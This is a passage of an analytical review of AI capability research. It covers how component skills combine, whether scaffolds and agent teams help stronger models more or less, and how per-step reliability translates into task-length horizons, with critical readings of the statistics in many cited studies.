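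The 20 intermediate scores fit neither rule exactly, partly because CrossEval measures average ratings, which do not multiply as success rates do. Multiplying GPT-4o's scores of 72.8 on reasoning and 78.1 on Spanish as percentages would give 57, but it scored 73.5 on the combination. Combined scores also depended on the grader, clustering slightly below the weaker skill's score when GPT-4o graded and slightly above it when Claude did.

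### Adding a second weak link

A more decisive test is to weaken a second skill. Under the product rule, this always lowers performance on the task, but under the minimum rule it does so only if the second skill becomes weaker than the first.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is a team only as strong as its weakest link?*, ran this test on a team of five AI agents that wrote software together: a product manager, an architect, a project manager, an engineer and a tester. All five started on Qwen Plus. The researchers then substituted a weaker model, Qwen1.5 32B, first in each role separately and then in more and more roles at once. The team almost always did worse with several weak members than with only one of them weak. Multiplying the effects measured for each role separately predicted the combined results well.

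This favors the product rule, but the evidence is limited. A weak engineer alone made the project fail, so both rules predict a completion rate of zero for any team with a weak engineer. The engineer was the fourth member to be replaced, so completion rates can distinguish the rules only for the teams with two and three weak members. The experiment also varied whole models in separate roles rather than the skills of one model.

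*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) applies the product rule to single models. It tests 15 models on prompts with up to twelve constraints, such as a word count or a forbidden letter. It then compares the share of answers that meet every constraint with the product of the separate pass rates. The share exceeds the product by 26 percentage points with one constraint and by about 1 point with twelve.

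The paper calls the surplus "synergy", but with only one constraint there is nothing to combine, so the 26 points must come from how the paper calculates pass rates, perhaps by averaging over prompts with many constraints. The close match at twelve constraints is also weak evidence of independence. If a model met each constraint 70% of the time, the product would be about 1%, which leaves little room for a difference. Meeting one constraint was barely correlated with meeting another (0.07 on average), which is better evidence of independence.

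### The general factor

It is hard to find out how skills combine by comparing many models, because strong models tend to be strong at everything. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found an average correlation of 0.56 between tasks. Psychologists find a similar pattern in human test scores and call the shared part the *general factor*.

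Burnell and colleagues found three factors rather than one, which they identified as comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Together these accounted for 82% of the variation in scores. The factors were correlated with one another, by between 0.22 and 0.51, and models trained to follow instructions scored higher on reasoning but lower on language modelling. The sample was small and the statistical fit was poor. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), a later study of other benchmarks found two factors, one of which contributed heavily to every score.

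With more data, a single number per model predicts most scores fairly well. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks with the equation

score = σ(α(C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and α how steeply scores rise with capability. The S-shaped function σ keeps the result between 0 and 100%. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the equation accounted for 81% of the variation on average.

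The exceptions show some specialisation. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test with images, while Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Ho and colleagues say they assumed for simplicity that one number could describe a model, although it cannot do so fully.

The general factor makes it hard to learn how skills combine. If all of a model's skills are at the same level *g*, the average, the minimum and the constant-elasticity function all give exactly *g*. The product of two skills gives *g*², which differs only in the shape of the curve, and a harder set of tasks could produce the same shape. A regression with an interaction term has the same problem. When two skills *a* and *b* are both close to *g*, *ab* is close to *g*², so the regression cannot distinguish complementary skills from additive skills measured on a nonlinear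 scale.

Only models that are much better at some skills than others can distinguish between the rules, and these models usually also differ from others in size, training data and developer. A correlation between skills also doesn't show that they strengthen each other. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* draws that conclusion from correlated abilities in people, but a common cause would be enough to produce the correlation. In Burnell and colleagues' data, larger models scored higher on all three factors, which would happen even if size improved each one separately.

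### Combining skills is a skill too

Training experiments avoid this problem by changing one skill in one model. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) taught Llama 3.1 8B to apply 25 functions, such as removing the vowels or reversing the words, to strings of letters. The functions had meaningless names like func_16, so the model could not guess what they did. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers on single functions, pairs such as f(g(x)), or a mixture of both.

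After training on single functions, the model got about 90% of single-function problems right. For pairs, the product rule predicts 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% and the minimum rule predicts 90%, but the model scored below 25% on pairs and close to zero on triples. After training on pairs, it scored 27% on triples and 64% on pairs made from functions that this stage of training had left out.

Both rules failed because they left out a third skill, working out which function to apply to what. Before the model was trained on pairs, more than half of its answers to triples ignored the nesting entirely. After training, none did, and most of the remaining failures were mistakes in applying a single function, so the weakest skill was now applying functions rather than combining them.

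Yuan and colleagues also tested whether the new skill carried over to Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. A model trained on pairs of string functions reached 35% accuracy on three-number problems, compared with about 20% for one trained on single functions. A model that hadn't first learned the basics of Countdown failed completely, even with training on pairs.

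This is close to a two-by-two experiment on abilities, but nobody tested the fourth combination, a model with neither the basics nor the training on pairs. If that model would also score about zero, the interaction is 35 − 20 − 0 + 0 = +15 points, which makes the two abilities strong complements. A score near zero may be almost inevitable for a model that has never learned how to play.

Other studies also find that models can have each skill a task needs and still fail to combine them. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained on two maths skills separately often scored above 69% on each but mostly failed problems that needed both. *STaD* (2026) reports that tests of isolated skills systematically overestimate what models can do when a task combines them. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of failures in AI agents, describes agents that make most of their tool calls correctly and still fail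 the whole task.

Practice on combined tasks is more useful than practice on single skills. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models to update data structures, for example by inserting an item into a list. Training on single operations did little for sequences of operations, while training on sequences mostly improved or preserved performance on single operations. The gap was widest when the model had to work through separate branches and merge the results. On these tasks, models trained on single steps were almost perfect at those steps but scored nearly zero on larger tasks. A small trial with tool calls showed the same asymmetry.

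Their explanation is that a long task puts the model in situations that single-step training rarely covers. If a model makes mistakes on 2% of single steps, and training covers the situations in a ten-step task in the right proportions, its chance of failing the task is at most 10 × 2% = 20%. If one kind of situation comes up five times as often in the task as in training, that limit rises to 100%, so a low error rate on single steps no longer guarantees any level of success on the task.

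Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills from scratch. *Select and Improve* (2026) finds no improvement on chains of three to five problems unless the model has already seen two-part examples in earlier training, and notes that this conflicts with the work of Yuan and colleagues. By contrast, *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) reports that a model trained on simple symbol-rewriting steps learned to solve problems that it had rarely solved before, even when allowed many more attempts.

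It is less disputed that a little practice at combining skills helps a lot. In *Composition-RL* (2026), training on two-part problems raised accuracy on three-part problems from 40% to 69% in a model with 4 billion parameters, and from 58% to 78% in one with 30 billion.

### Slow progress, then a large gain

When a task needs several skills, improving most of them may achieve little until the last one catches up. Suppose a task needs five skills, each at 30%, and a developer raises them to 95% one at a time:

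| Skills improved | Average | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 0.2% | 30% |
| 1 | 43% | 0.8% | 30% |
| 2 | 56% | 2.4% | 30% |
| 3 | 69% | 7.7% | 30% |
| 4 | 82% | 24.4% | 30% |
| 5 | 95% | 77.4% | 95% |

Under the product rule, the first improvement adds about half a point and the last adds 53 points, although each multiplies the score by about 3.2. Under the minimum rule, the first four improvements add nothing. Under both rules, the skill that improves last appears to account for most of the gain, even though it would have added almost nothing had it improved first.

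Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, observed this pattern in small image generators. They trained the models on a few combinations of shape, color and size, then asked for a small blue triangle, a combination missing from the training data. The models learned shape and size early but kept drawing the triangle in red. They got the color right only after about 40 passes through the training data, and the combined score then rose suddenly.

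That score is the product of the scores for shape, color and size, so its multiplicative form was partly built in. An average of the three rose smoothly. But the model was still slow to learn color, and it couldn't produce a small blue triangle until it had.

Okawa and colleagues also give a simple formula for the delay. If a model has a chance *p* of learning each of *n* skills in any step of training, independently of the others, and never forgets one, the chance that it has all of them after *t* steps is

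P = (1 − (1 − p)^t)^n.

Suppose a model has a 5% chance (p) of learning each missing skill at each step, independently of the others. It then takes 45 steps to reach a 90% chance of having one particular skill, 72 steps for four skills, and 89 for ten. Tasks that need many skills therefore become possible later but close together, even though no skill helps the model learn another. A burst of new abilities can come from static complementarity alone (tasks needing several skills at once), without a capability cascade (some skills helping the model learn others).

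The gain is more sudden when the skills improve unevenly. If all five skills in the table rose together from 30% to 95% in equal steps, the minimum and the average would both rise by 13 points each time. The product would go from 0.2% to 1.5%, 5.5%, 15.6%, 37.1% and 77.4%, which is still steep but easier to anticipate than the staircase. The general factor suggests that skills often do rise together, so the largest jumps should come from skills that lag behind the rest, as combining functions did in the experiment by Yuan and colleagues.

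## Do stronger models gain more or less from added components?

Stronger models gain less from elaborate scaffolds on the best-studied coding tasks, but at least one planning component hurts a weak model and helps stronger ones. In both cases, the scaffold's effect depends on the model's general strength. If a richer scaffold adds 10 points for a weak model and 15 for a strong one, progress in models and scaffolds compounds. If it adds only 5 for the strong model, the scaffold partly substitutes for ability.

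### Coding scaffolds

*Elicitation* means bringing out what a model can do through better tools, prompts and scaffolds. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a simple scaffold with a command shell, Python and a file editor. The model solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 62.2% in the best public scaffold. High-scoring public scaffolds typically use more computing power or contain prompts written for the benchmark.

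A 29-point gap for one model can't show whether stronger models gain more or less, because that requires a second model for comparison. But Pimpale and colleagues also forecast scores for January 2026 of 54% with low elicitation and 87% with high elicitation. That gap of 33 points is close to the earlier 29.

The gap between scaffolds seems to have narrowed as models have become stronger. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, reports scores for GPT-4o from 23.2% to 38.8%, depending on the scaffold. For the stronger Claude Opus 4 and 4.5, scores range from 73.2% to 77.6%. One of the higher scores, 76.8%, came from a minimal scaffold called mini-SWE-agent. That score is 23 points above the low-elicitation forecast, but the forecast used a different simple scaffold, and the forecasters had warned that their method ignored recent gains from computing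 power spent while a model runs.

The range also narrows in log-odds, from 0.74 for GPT-4o to 0.24 for the Opus models, so the narrowing is not just an effect of measuring in percentage points. However, the survey collected these scores from different teams, and the second range mixes two models. *Beyond the Model* (2026) makes a better-matched comparison on the same benchmark. It finds that complex scaffolds initially beat mini-SWE-agent by 9.6 to 13.6 points, and that this lead generally shrinks as models improve. The lead also shrank on 300 SWE-bench Pro tasks between Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and Qwen3.7-Max. But *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026), which appears to summarise the same experiments, reports the opposite pattern on open-ended repository work. Fixing a described bug may have become easy enough that strong models need little help.

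METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has tested whether the choice of scaffold affects how well models do on longer tasks. It measures the time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) at which a model is predicted to succeed half the time. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares those two commercial coding scaffolds with METR's own, ReAct and Triframe. ReAct is a plain loop of acting and reading the result. Triframe adds an adviser, several proposed actions at each step, and raters that choose among them.

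Claude Opus 4.5 had a longer time horizon in Claude Code than in ReAct in 50.7% of bootstrap samples (random redraws of the data). GPT-5 did better in Codex than in Triframe in 14.5% of them. Neither difference is statistically significant. Quadrupling the token budget for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, to 32 million, barely changed its result.

The forum post *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that much of the recent progress in real-world use came from Claude Code and Codex rather than from better models, and that METR's measurements miss it. The direct comparison is evidence against METR's scaffolds being much worse, at least on METR's tasks, but it does not settle the point about real use, because people usually supervise Claude Code and Codex. When GPT-5 worked alone in Codex, it sometimes ended by offering further help, even though there was no user to reply. The comparison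 also covered only two models, both strong, so it cannot show whether weaker ones would have gained more.

### Teams of agents

Developers can also add more agents. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations, using six benchmarks and models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In an independent team, agents work separately and a final step merges their answers. In a centralised team, an orchestrator assigns and checks the work. In a decentralised team, the agents debate, and a hybrid team combines an orchestrator with some discussion. Teams and single agents had the same tools, prompts and total computing budget.

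| Benchmark | Single agent | Best kind of team | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | 34.7% | +2.9 |
| Terminal-Bench (command line) | 34.4% | 35.0% | +0.6 |
| Finance Agent | 34.9% | 63.1% | +28.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 52.2% | 51.1% | −1.1 |
| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 56.8% | 34.6% | −22.2 |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | 66.4% | +3.5 |

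The relative effects range from +80.8% for centralised teams on financial analysis to −70.0% for independent teams on PlanCraft. The independent teams' success rate on PlanCraft fell to 17.0%. Financial analysis divides into parts that agents can research in parallel. PlanCraft tasks involve crafting an item in Minecraft, which takes a few steps in a fixed order, and the teams spent much of their budget on messages about those steps.

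Kim and colleagues summarise the results in a regression that predicts the success rate from 19 terms, with each predictor measured in standard deviations from its mean. The coefficient they emphasise, β = −0.236, belongs to the product of the single-agent score and the logarithm of the number of agents. The number of agents has a coefficient of +0.040 on its own. With the other predictors held fixed, raising the logged number of agents by one standard deviation therefore changes the predicted success rate by

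0.040 − 0.236z,

where z is the single-agent score in standard deviations above the mean. On a task of average difficulty, extra agents add 4 points. On one where single agents score a standard deviation above average, extra agents cost about 20. The effect is zero at z = 0.17, which the paper converts to a single-agent success rate of about 45%.

That threshold probably reflects the choice of benchmarks more than how agents behave. The +0.040 is not distinguishable from zero, and when the average effect of extra agents is close to zero, the crossing point has to fall near the average baseline, which was 46.6% for single agents in this experiment. The pattern in the table also depends heavily on Finance Agent and PlanCraft. Without them, the best team's gain hardly changes with the baseline, and the benchmark with the highest baseline shows a small gain.

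The second coefficient, β = −0.096, is for the product of a task's number of tools and the system's efficiency. Efficiency is the system's success rate divided by the number of turns it takes relative to a single agent. Single agents have an efficiency of 0.466 and hybrid teams 0.074. Kim and colleagues conclude that tool-heavy tasks suffer most from the costs of coordination. Taken literally, though, the negative sign means efficiency helps less when there are more tools, which would favor teams. The scores do not support the conclusion either. The best team gained slightly on Workbench, which has 16 tools, and the largest losses were on PlanCraft, which has four.

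The full regression has an R² of only 0.373 on scores it was not fitted to. A simpler version that uses only the model's intelligence score, the number of tools and the number of agents reaches 0.360, so all the coordination measures and all nine interactions together add only 0.013. When Kim and colleagues applied the full regression to three newer models, it incorrectly predicted for each one that the hybrid team would come first.

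Neither coefficient stays significant when the analysis accounts for correlation between results from the same benchmark (p = 0.105 for −0.236 and p = 0.205 for −0.096). The positive coefficient of the single-agent score, +0.250, does stay significant. It means only that configurations score higher on tasks that a single agent also does well, although the paper presents it as confirmation that returns diminish as agents get better.

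### Is the shrinking gain just a ceiling?

Scores cannot exceed 100%, so a team has less room to improve on a single agent that already does well, whatever the extra agents do. Kim and colleagues do not directly address this objection. They check for related results, multiple comparisons and a different measure of model ability, but every version of their analysis uses success rates rather than log-odds as the outcome.

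Their data partly answer the question, because some teams scored lower than a single agent, and a ceiling on scores cannot explain a loss. On PlanCraft, every kind of team did much worse than a single agent, even though the single agent had plenty of room to improve. The losses on SWE-bench Verified look similar at first. The two weakest models, GPT-5 nano and Gemini 2.0 Flash, gained 26 and 15 points on average across the four kinds of team, while all six models that scored 50% or more as single agents lost between 5 and 25 points.

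Chance could explain part of this reversal. Each score comes from only 20 tasks, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about 11 points. A single agent that scores high by luck makes every team compared with it look worse, and one that scores low by luck makes them look better. Results on Terminal-Bench fit this explanation. GPT-5 gained 16 points from a surprisingly low baseline of 30%, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 21 from a baseline of 45%, and the two weakest models gained nothing. Kim and colleagues report that their 45% rule fits 94% of the cases on these two benchmarks, but errors in the baseline would also tend to produce this pattern. Running the single agent twice, once to set the baseline and once to measure the gain, would remove this bias.

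The regression also tests model strength more directly, using terms that combine a model's general intelligence score with efficiency and with the amount of communication. Both terms are close to zero (−0.011 and −0.016). If teams do help less when a single agent is already good at a task, that seems to depend on skill at the particular task rather than on general intelligence. For example, the three newer models have the same intelligence score, but as single agents on BrowseComp-Plus they scored 45%, 36% and 34%. Their best teams scored 48%, 50% and 48%, so the first model gained 3 points and the others gained 14 each.

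### Memory and tools

*Remember When It Matters* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds a separate memory agent to two models of different strength. The memory agent watches the main agent work, keeps notes on requirements and failed attempts, and decides at each step whether to send a reminder.

| Benchmark | Main model | Without memory | With memory | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.6% | 45.9% | +8.3 |
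| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 43.5% | 45.9% | +2.4 |
| τ²-Bench (customer service) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55.0% | 61.8% | +6.8 |
| τ²-Bench (customer service) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 66.2% | 68.7% | +2.5 |

Memory's effect on the score was 5.9 points lower for the stronger model on the first benchmark and 4.3 points lower on the second. The interaction is also negative in log-odds (−0.25 and −0.17), and none of the scores is near 100%. This suggests that memory partly substitutes for model strength, but the standard errors are roughly 8 and 4 points, even if running the same tasks in each condition reduces them as much as it usually does. The design also favors the weaker model. The memory agent ran on Opus 4.6 throughout, so Sonnet received advice from a stronger model while Opus received advice from the same model. A fairer test would run each memory agent on the same model as the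 agent it advises.

Tools do not consistently help larger models more or less than smaller ones. Żywot, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters in *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* On GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning, direct access to tools added 10.4 points for the smaller model and 11.5 for the larger. The larger model gained 4.9 points more than the smaller on competition mathematics and 6.0 points less on questions that combine several facts. Across all five benchmarks, the larger model gained an average of 0.3 points less. Both models are small and old by the standards of late 2026, and most of their scores are low.

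*The Harness Is the Model* (2026) compares five scaffolds, including one with long memory and one with a reviewer, on 156 cases about banking rules. The choice of scaffold made a significant difference for DeepSeek V4 Flash (p = 0.003) but not for V4.1 Flash (p = 0.92). The upgrade may have made the scaffold unnecessary, but the direct test for an interaction across all four models was not significant at the 5% level (p = 0.07).

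### Planning and review on GAIA

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against a general rule of diminishing gains. Starace preregistered the prediction that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold. The experiment tested five models with each of three scaffolds and gave each combination three attempts at 139 questions. The scaffolds were ReAct, planner-actor-rater, and planner-then-executor. In planner-actor-rater, one role plans, another acts, and a third checks the answer and can send the work back. In planner-then-executor, the model writes a plan without using tools, then carries it out from a fresh prompt without review.

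These results are from the harder of the two levels tested. A software fault ended many of the Claude models' runs in the two planning scaffolds. The main figures count those runs as failures, and the figures in brackets exclude them.

| Model | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-then-executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4% | 42.6% (50.7%) | 22.5% (24.5%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 62.0% (74.4%) | 59.7% (71.0%) |
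| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | 69.8% (83.7%) | 65.5% (82.4%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% |

The largest gap between scaffolds is 28 points, for Opus, the strongest of the three Claude models. Counting the failed runs reduces it to 14. The true figure is probably in between, because the fault involved fetching web pages and may have occurred more often on difficult questions. The effect of the scaffold differs between models whether or not the failed runs are counted (p < 0.0001). Starace had predicted a smaller gap for stronger models, but this pattern appears only on the easier level with the failed runs excluded, where the gap is 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus.

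Comparisons with ReAct are also weaker because it had a web browser, while the two planning scaffolds shared the same search tool and text editor. Moving from planner-then-executor to planner-actor-rater adds a reviewer and lets the agent revise its plan. On the harder level, this raised Haiku's score by 20 points (26 without the failed runs) and Opus's by 4 (1 without them), but lowered Gemini's by 11. Neither Opus figure is distinguishable from zero. Review and replanning therefore look like substitutes for general ability. In the same experiment, planning ahead looks like a complement to it, since planner-then-executor scored 9 points lower than ReAct with Haiku and 10 points higher with Opus.

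Starace turned off the models' built-in reasoning to save money. A model that reasons before it acts already does some of its own planning, so the planning scaffolds might add less in normal use. Starace's results also differ from METR's preliminary ones. In METR's tests, GPT-5 did better with Triframe and Opus 4.5 with ReAct, whereas on GAIA the planner-actor-rater scaffold, which is loosely based on Triframe, clearly helped Opus 4.7 and barely changed GPT-5.5's score. *It's Not the Capability* (2026) likewise finds no steady trend with model strength in 432 runs. A frontier chat model did best with a light scaffold and a frontier reasoning model with a strict one.

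### Components that need a strong enough model

A component may be useless until a model is good enough to use it. A memory full of wrong notes does not help, nor does a plan the model cannot follow. If so, early tests on weak models would lead developers to discard components that later become valuable, and an improvement in the model could suddenly make several of them work.

A component's gain can grow with model strength even if the two don't compound. A component with a constant effect in log-odds adds the most percentage points to scores near 50%, so it can seem to start working in medium-strength models and become unnecessary in stronger ones. A crossover, in which the component harms weak models and helps strong ones, would be better evidence of compounding.

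The closest case is Starace's planner-then-executor scaffold, which cut Haiku's score on the easier GAIA questions from 46% to 23% and raised Sonnet's from 66% to 73%. Haiku's loss is too large to be plausibly due to chance, but Sonnet's gain is statistically significant only when the failed runs are excluded. The change of tools does not explain Haiku's loss, because Haiku still scored 46% with the same tools in the planner-actor-rater scaffold.

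The memory study is a smaller example where the strength of the memory agent varies instead. Wu and colleagues paired a fixed main agent with a memory agent running on Qwen3.5-27B. Before training in memory management, the memory agent lowered the average reward on a set of terminal tasks from 0.709 to 0.693. After training, it raised the reward to 0.734. The main agent solved 56 tasks without memory, 54 with the memory agent before training, and 58 after, so the harm before training could easily be noise.

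Żywot and colleagues varied ability by switching the 8-billion-parameter model's explicit reasoning on and off. Without reasoning, moving from no tools to tools used through specialised sub-agents raised scores by 1.7 points in competition mathematics and lowered them by 2.5 on graduate-level science questions. With reasoning switched on in the agent directing the sub-agents, the same change added 18.3 and 8.6 points. The interactions are +16.6 and +11.1 points, and those on the other three benchmarks are positive but small. The mathematics scores move in steps that imply only about 60 questions, so the standard error of that interaction is about 11 points. The apparent switch from substitutes to complements between Liu's 8B and 70B models would also be consistent with a threshold, but it nearly disappears when averaged over the settings of the other components.

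A component could become usable as models improve and then unnecessary as they learn to do its job, so its gains would rise and then fall. The gains from planner-then-executor over ReAct on the harder GAIA questions follow this pattern. From the model with the lowest ReAct score to the one with the highest, they are −9, +7, +10, +17 and +6 points, and they also rise and then fall in log-odds. But the five models come from three companies, the scaffolds had different tools, and the final drop depends on GPT-5.5 alone. Testing one component on five or more models from the same family, with enough tasks to detect a loss in the weakest models, would show whether the pattern is real.

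## How do small gains in reliability become large gains in task length?

Reliability matters more on longer tasks, because every extra step is another chance to fail. Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others, and a single mistake ruins the task. It then completes a task of *n* steps with probability pⁿ. Its 50% horizon, the number of steps it can complete half the time, comes from setting pⁿ equal to 0.5:

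n = ln 0.5 / ln p.

When errors are rare, this is close to 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon:

| Success per step | Error rate | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Success on 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 2% | 34 steps | 11 steps | 13% |
| 99% | 1% | 69 steps | 22 steps | 37% |
| 99.5% | 0.5% | 138 steps | 45 steps | 61% |

The length of task that the agent can complete quadruples from the first row to the last, but a test of single steps would show a gain of only 1.5 percentage points.

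### Independent improvements can look like synergy

A hypothetical agent has the 2% error rate in the first row. Better planning halves its errors, and self-correction repairs half of the remaining errors before they do any harm. The two improvements are independent because each halves the rate of fatal errors whether or not the agent has the other.

Either improvement alone raises the horizon from 34 steps to 69, and both together raise it to 138. The gains are superadditive in steps, with the combined gain exceeding the sum of the separate gains by 34, but they are additive on a logarithmic scale, as independent doublings always are.

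Most benchmarks report success rates rather than horizons, and then the answer depends on how long the tasks are. The interactions in this table come from unrounded success rates:

| Task length | Neither | Planning | Self-correction | Both | Interaction in points | Interaction in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 steps | 55% | 74% | 74% | 86% | −7 | −0.09 |
| 100 steps | 13% | 37% | 37% | 61% | +1 | −0.35 |
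| 300 steps | 0.2% | 4.9% | 4.9% | 22% | +13 | −1.38 |

In percentage points, the combined gain is smaller than the sum of the separate gains at 30 steps, close to the sum at 100, and much larger at 300. Independent improvements therefore look like synergy on long tasks, just as they did on hard tasks in the earlier example.

Log-odds lead to the opposite conclusion on the longest tasks. Over 300 steps, the agent makes an average of 6 fatal errors with neither improvement, 3 with one improvement and 1.5 with both. Its success rates are therefore close to e⁻⁶, e⁻³ and e⁻¹·⁵. Each improvement halves the error rate, but the second looks weaker in log-odds because it prevents only 1.5 errors, while the first prevents 3.

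For a chain of steps like this, it is better to compare the logarithms of the horizons. If all the tasks are the same length, a researcher can instead compare ln(−ln P), where P is the success rate. This is roughly the logarithm of the expected number of fatal errors, and on this scale the interaction is close to zero in every row.

Measuring in steps can even hide substitution, where each improvement makes the other less useful. Suppose good planning prevents some of the errors that are easiest to repair, so that self-correction fixes only 40% of the remaining errors instead of 50%. The horizon with both improvements is then 115 steps, and the interaction in steps is still +11.

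### Long plans with simple steps

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) used the same formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to argue that tests of short tasks make progress look slower than it is. A model's horizon doubles when its success rate per step rises from 98% to 99%, and doubles again at 99.5% and at 99.75%. The horizon therefore grows exponentially even though each gain in the success rate is half the size of the one before.

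They also tested how long models can carry out a plan without making a mistake. Each model received a dictionary that assigned whole numbers from −99 to 99 to common five-letter words. On every turn it got one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The researchers supplied both the plan and the knowledge, so any failure had to be a mistake in carrying out the steps.

All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best model in this test, Qwen3 32B, had made a mistake in more than half its runs within 15 turns. At 99% success per turn, that would have taken 69 turns. First-turn accuracy overstates reliability, though, because the total starts at zero and the model has nothing to add.

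Success on individual turns also fell as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of errors. The more errors the history contained, the worse the model did at turn 100, an effect they call *self-conditioning*. Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were almost perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history but also did worse after a faulty one. Qwen3 models that reason before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

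Self-conditioning begins only after the first error, so it can't explain why the error-free runs were so short. It matters for agents that can recover from errors, because an unrepaired error makes the next one more likely.

Agents on realistic tasks show a similar pattern. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) cites a coding agent whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. Edits that fail once may be harder, which could explain the gap. The paper also cites a comparison of repeated runs that controlled for the model and the task. After one tool call departed from the usual sequence, the next was 22.7 percentage points more likely to do so.

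In a final test, Sinha and colleagues gave models many words at once and looked for the longest list each could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 reached 2,176 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors were independent and equally likely at every step, GPT-5 would have made one error in about 9,750 steps and Gemini one in about 540. Their success rates per step would differ by less than a fifth of a percentage point, even though GPT-5's list was 18 times as long. These models date from 2025, and adding numbers is much simpler than most work people give to agents.

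### A half-life for AI agents

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) applies the basic model to METR's results on 170 tasks, mostly in software, measuring task length in minutes of human working time instead of steps. If an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute, its success rate decays exponentially as tasks get longer, and its 50% time horizon is its half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

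The model also predicts horizons at other success rates. The 80% horizon should be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.32 times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about one-seventieth of it. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had estimated an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. Their ratio is 0.25, and Ord considered the difference from 0.32 to be within the margin of error. The exponential curve fitted the data roughly as well as METR's logistic curve, with one parameter instead of two.

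People did better on long tasks than a constant failure rate would predict. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which implies a 6% success rate at 12 hours, but their actual rate was above 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or that the curve mixes people of different ability.

In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate for AI agents as well. The new analysis used a more flexible curve,

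S(t) = exp[−(t/s)ᵏ],

where S is the success rate on tasks of length t and s sets the scale. Read as a description of a single run, the failure rate falls during the task if k is below 1, stays constant if k is 1 and rises if k is above 1. The best fits were about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people.

With k = 0.6, doubling the length of a task that an agent completes half the time lowers its success rate to 35%, compared with 25% when k = 1. But the lower k also implies less success on tasks shorter than the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon falls to 0.15 times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon to less than a thousandth of it. METR's logistic curve fits slightly better still and gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long as the k = 0.6 curve does, so Ord calls such estimates "deeply uncertain".

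A good fit is also weak evidence of how agents fail. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compares exponential decay with METR's logistic curve on problems from Project Euler, a collection of mathematical programming puzzles, and finds that the two rank models similarly.

### Tasks that an agent always or never solves

The fitted failure rate can fall even if agents don't become more reliable as they work. This happens when some tasks are harder than others, as Ord noted in a footnote in 2025. Suppose an agent has a constant error rate of 0.5% per step on half of its tasks and 4% on the other half, and every error is fatal. Its 50% horizon over all tasks is 41 steps. At 82 steps it still succeeds 35% of the time, the same as with k = 0.6. Among runs that have not yet failed, the average error rate falls from 2.25% at the start to 1.0% after 50 steps, because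 most of the remaining runs are on easy tasks.

Zhao (2026) proves a general version of this point in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*. When a logistic or flexible curve seems to show a falling failure rate, a mixture of tasks whose rates all stay constant, or all rise during the task, can produce exactly the same curve. No amount of data on success by task length can distinguish these cases, though repeated runs of the same task can help.

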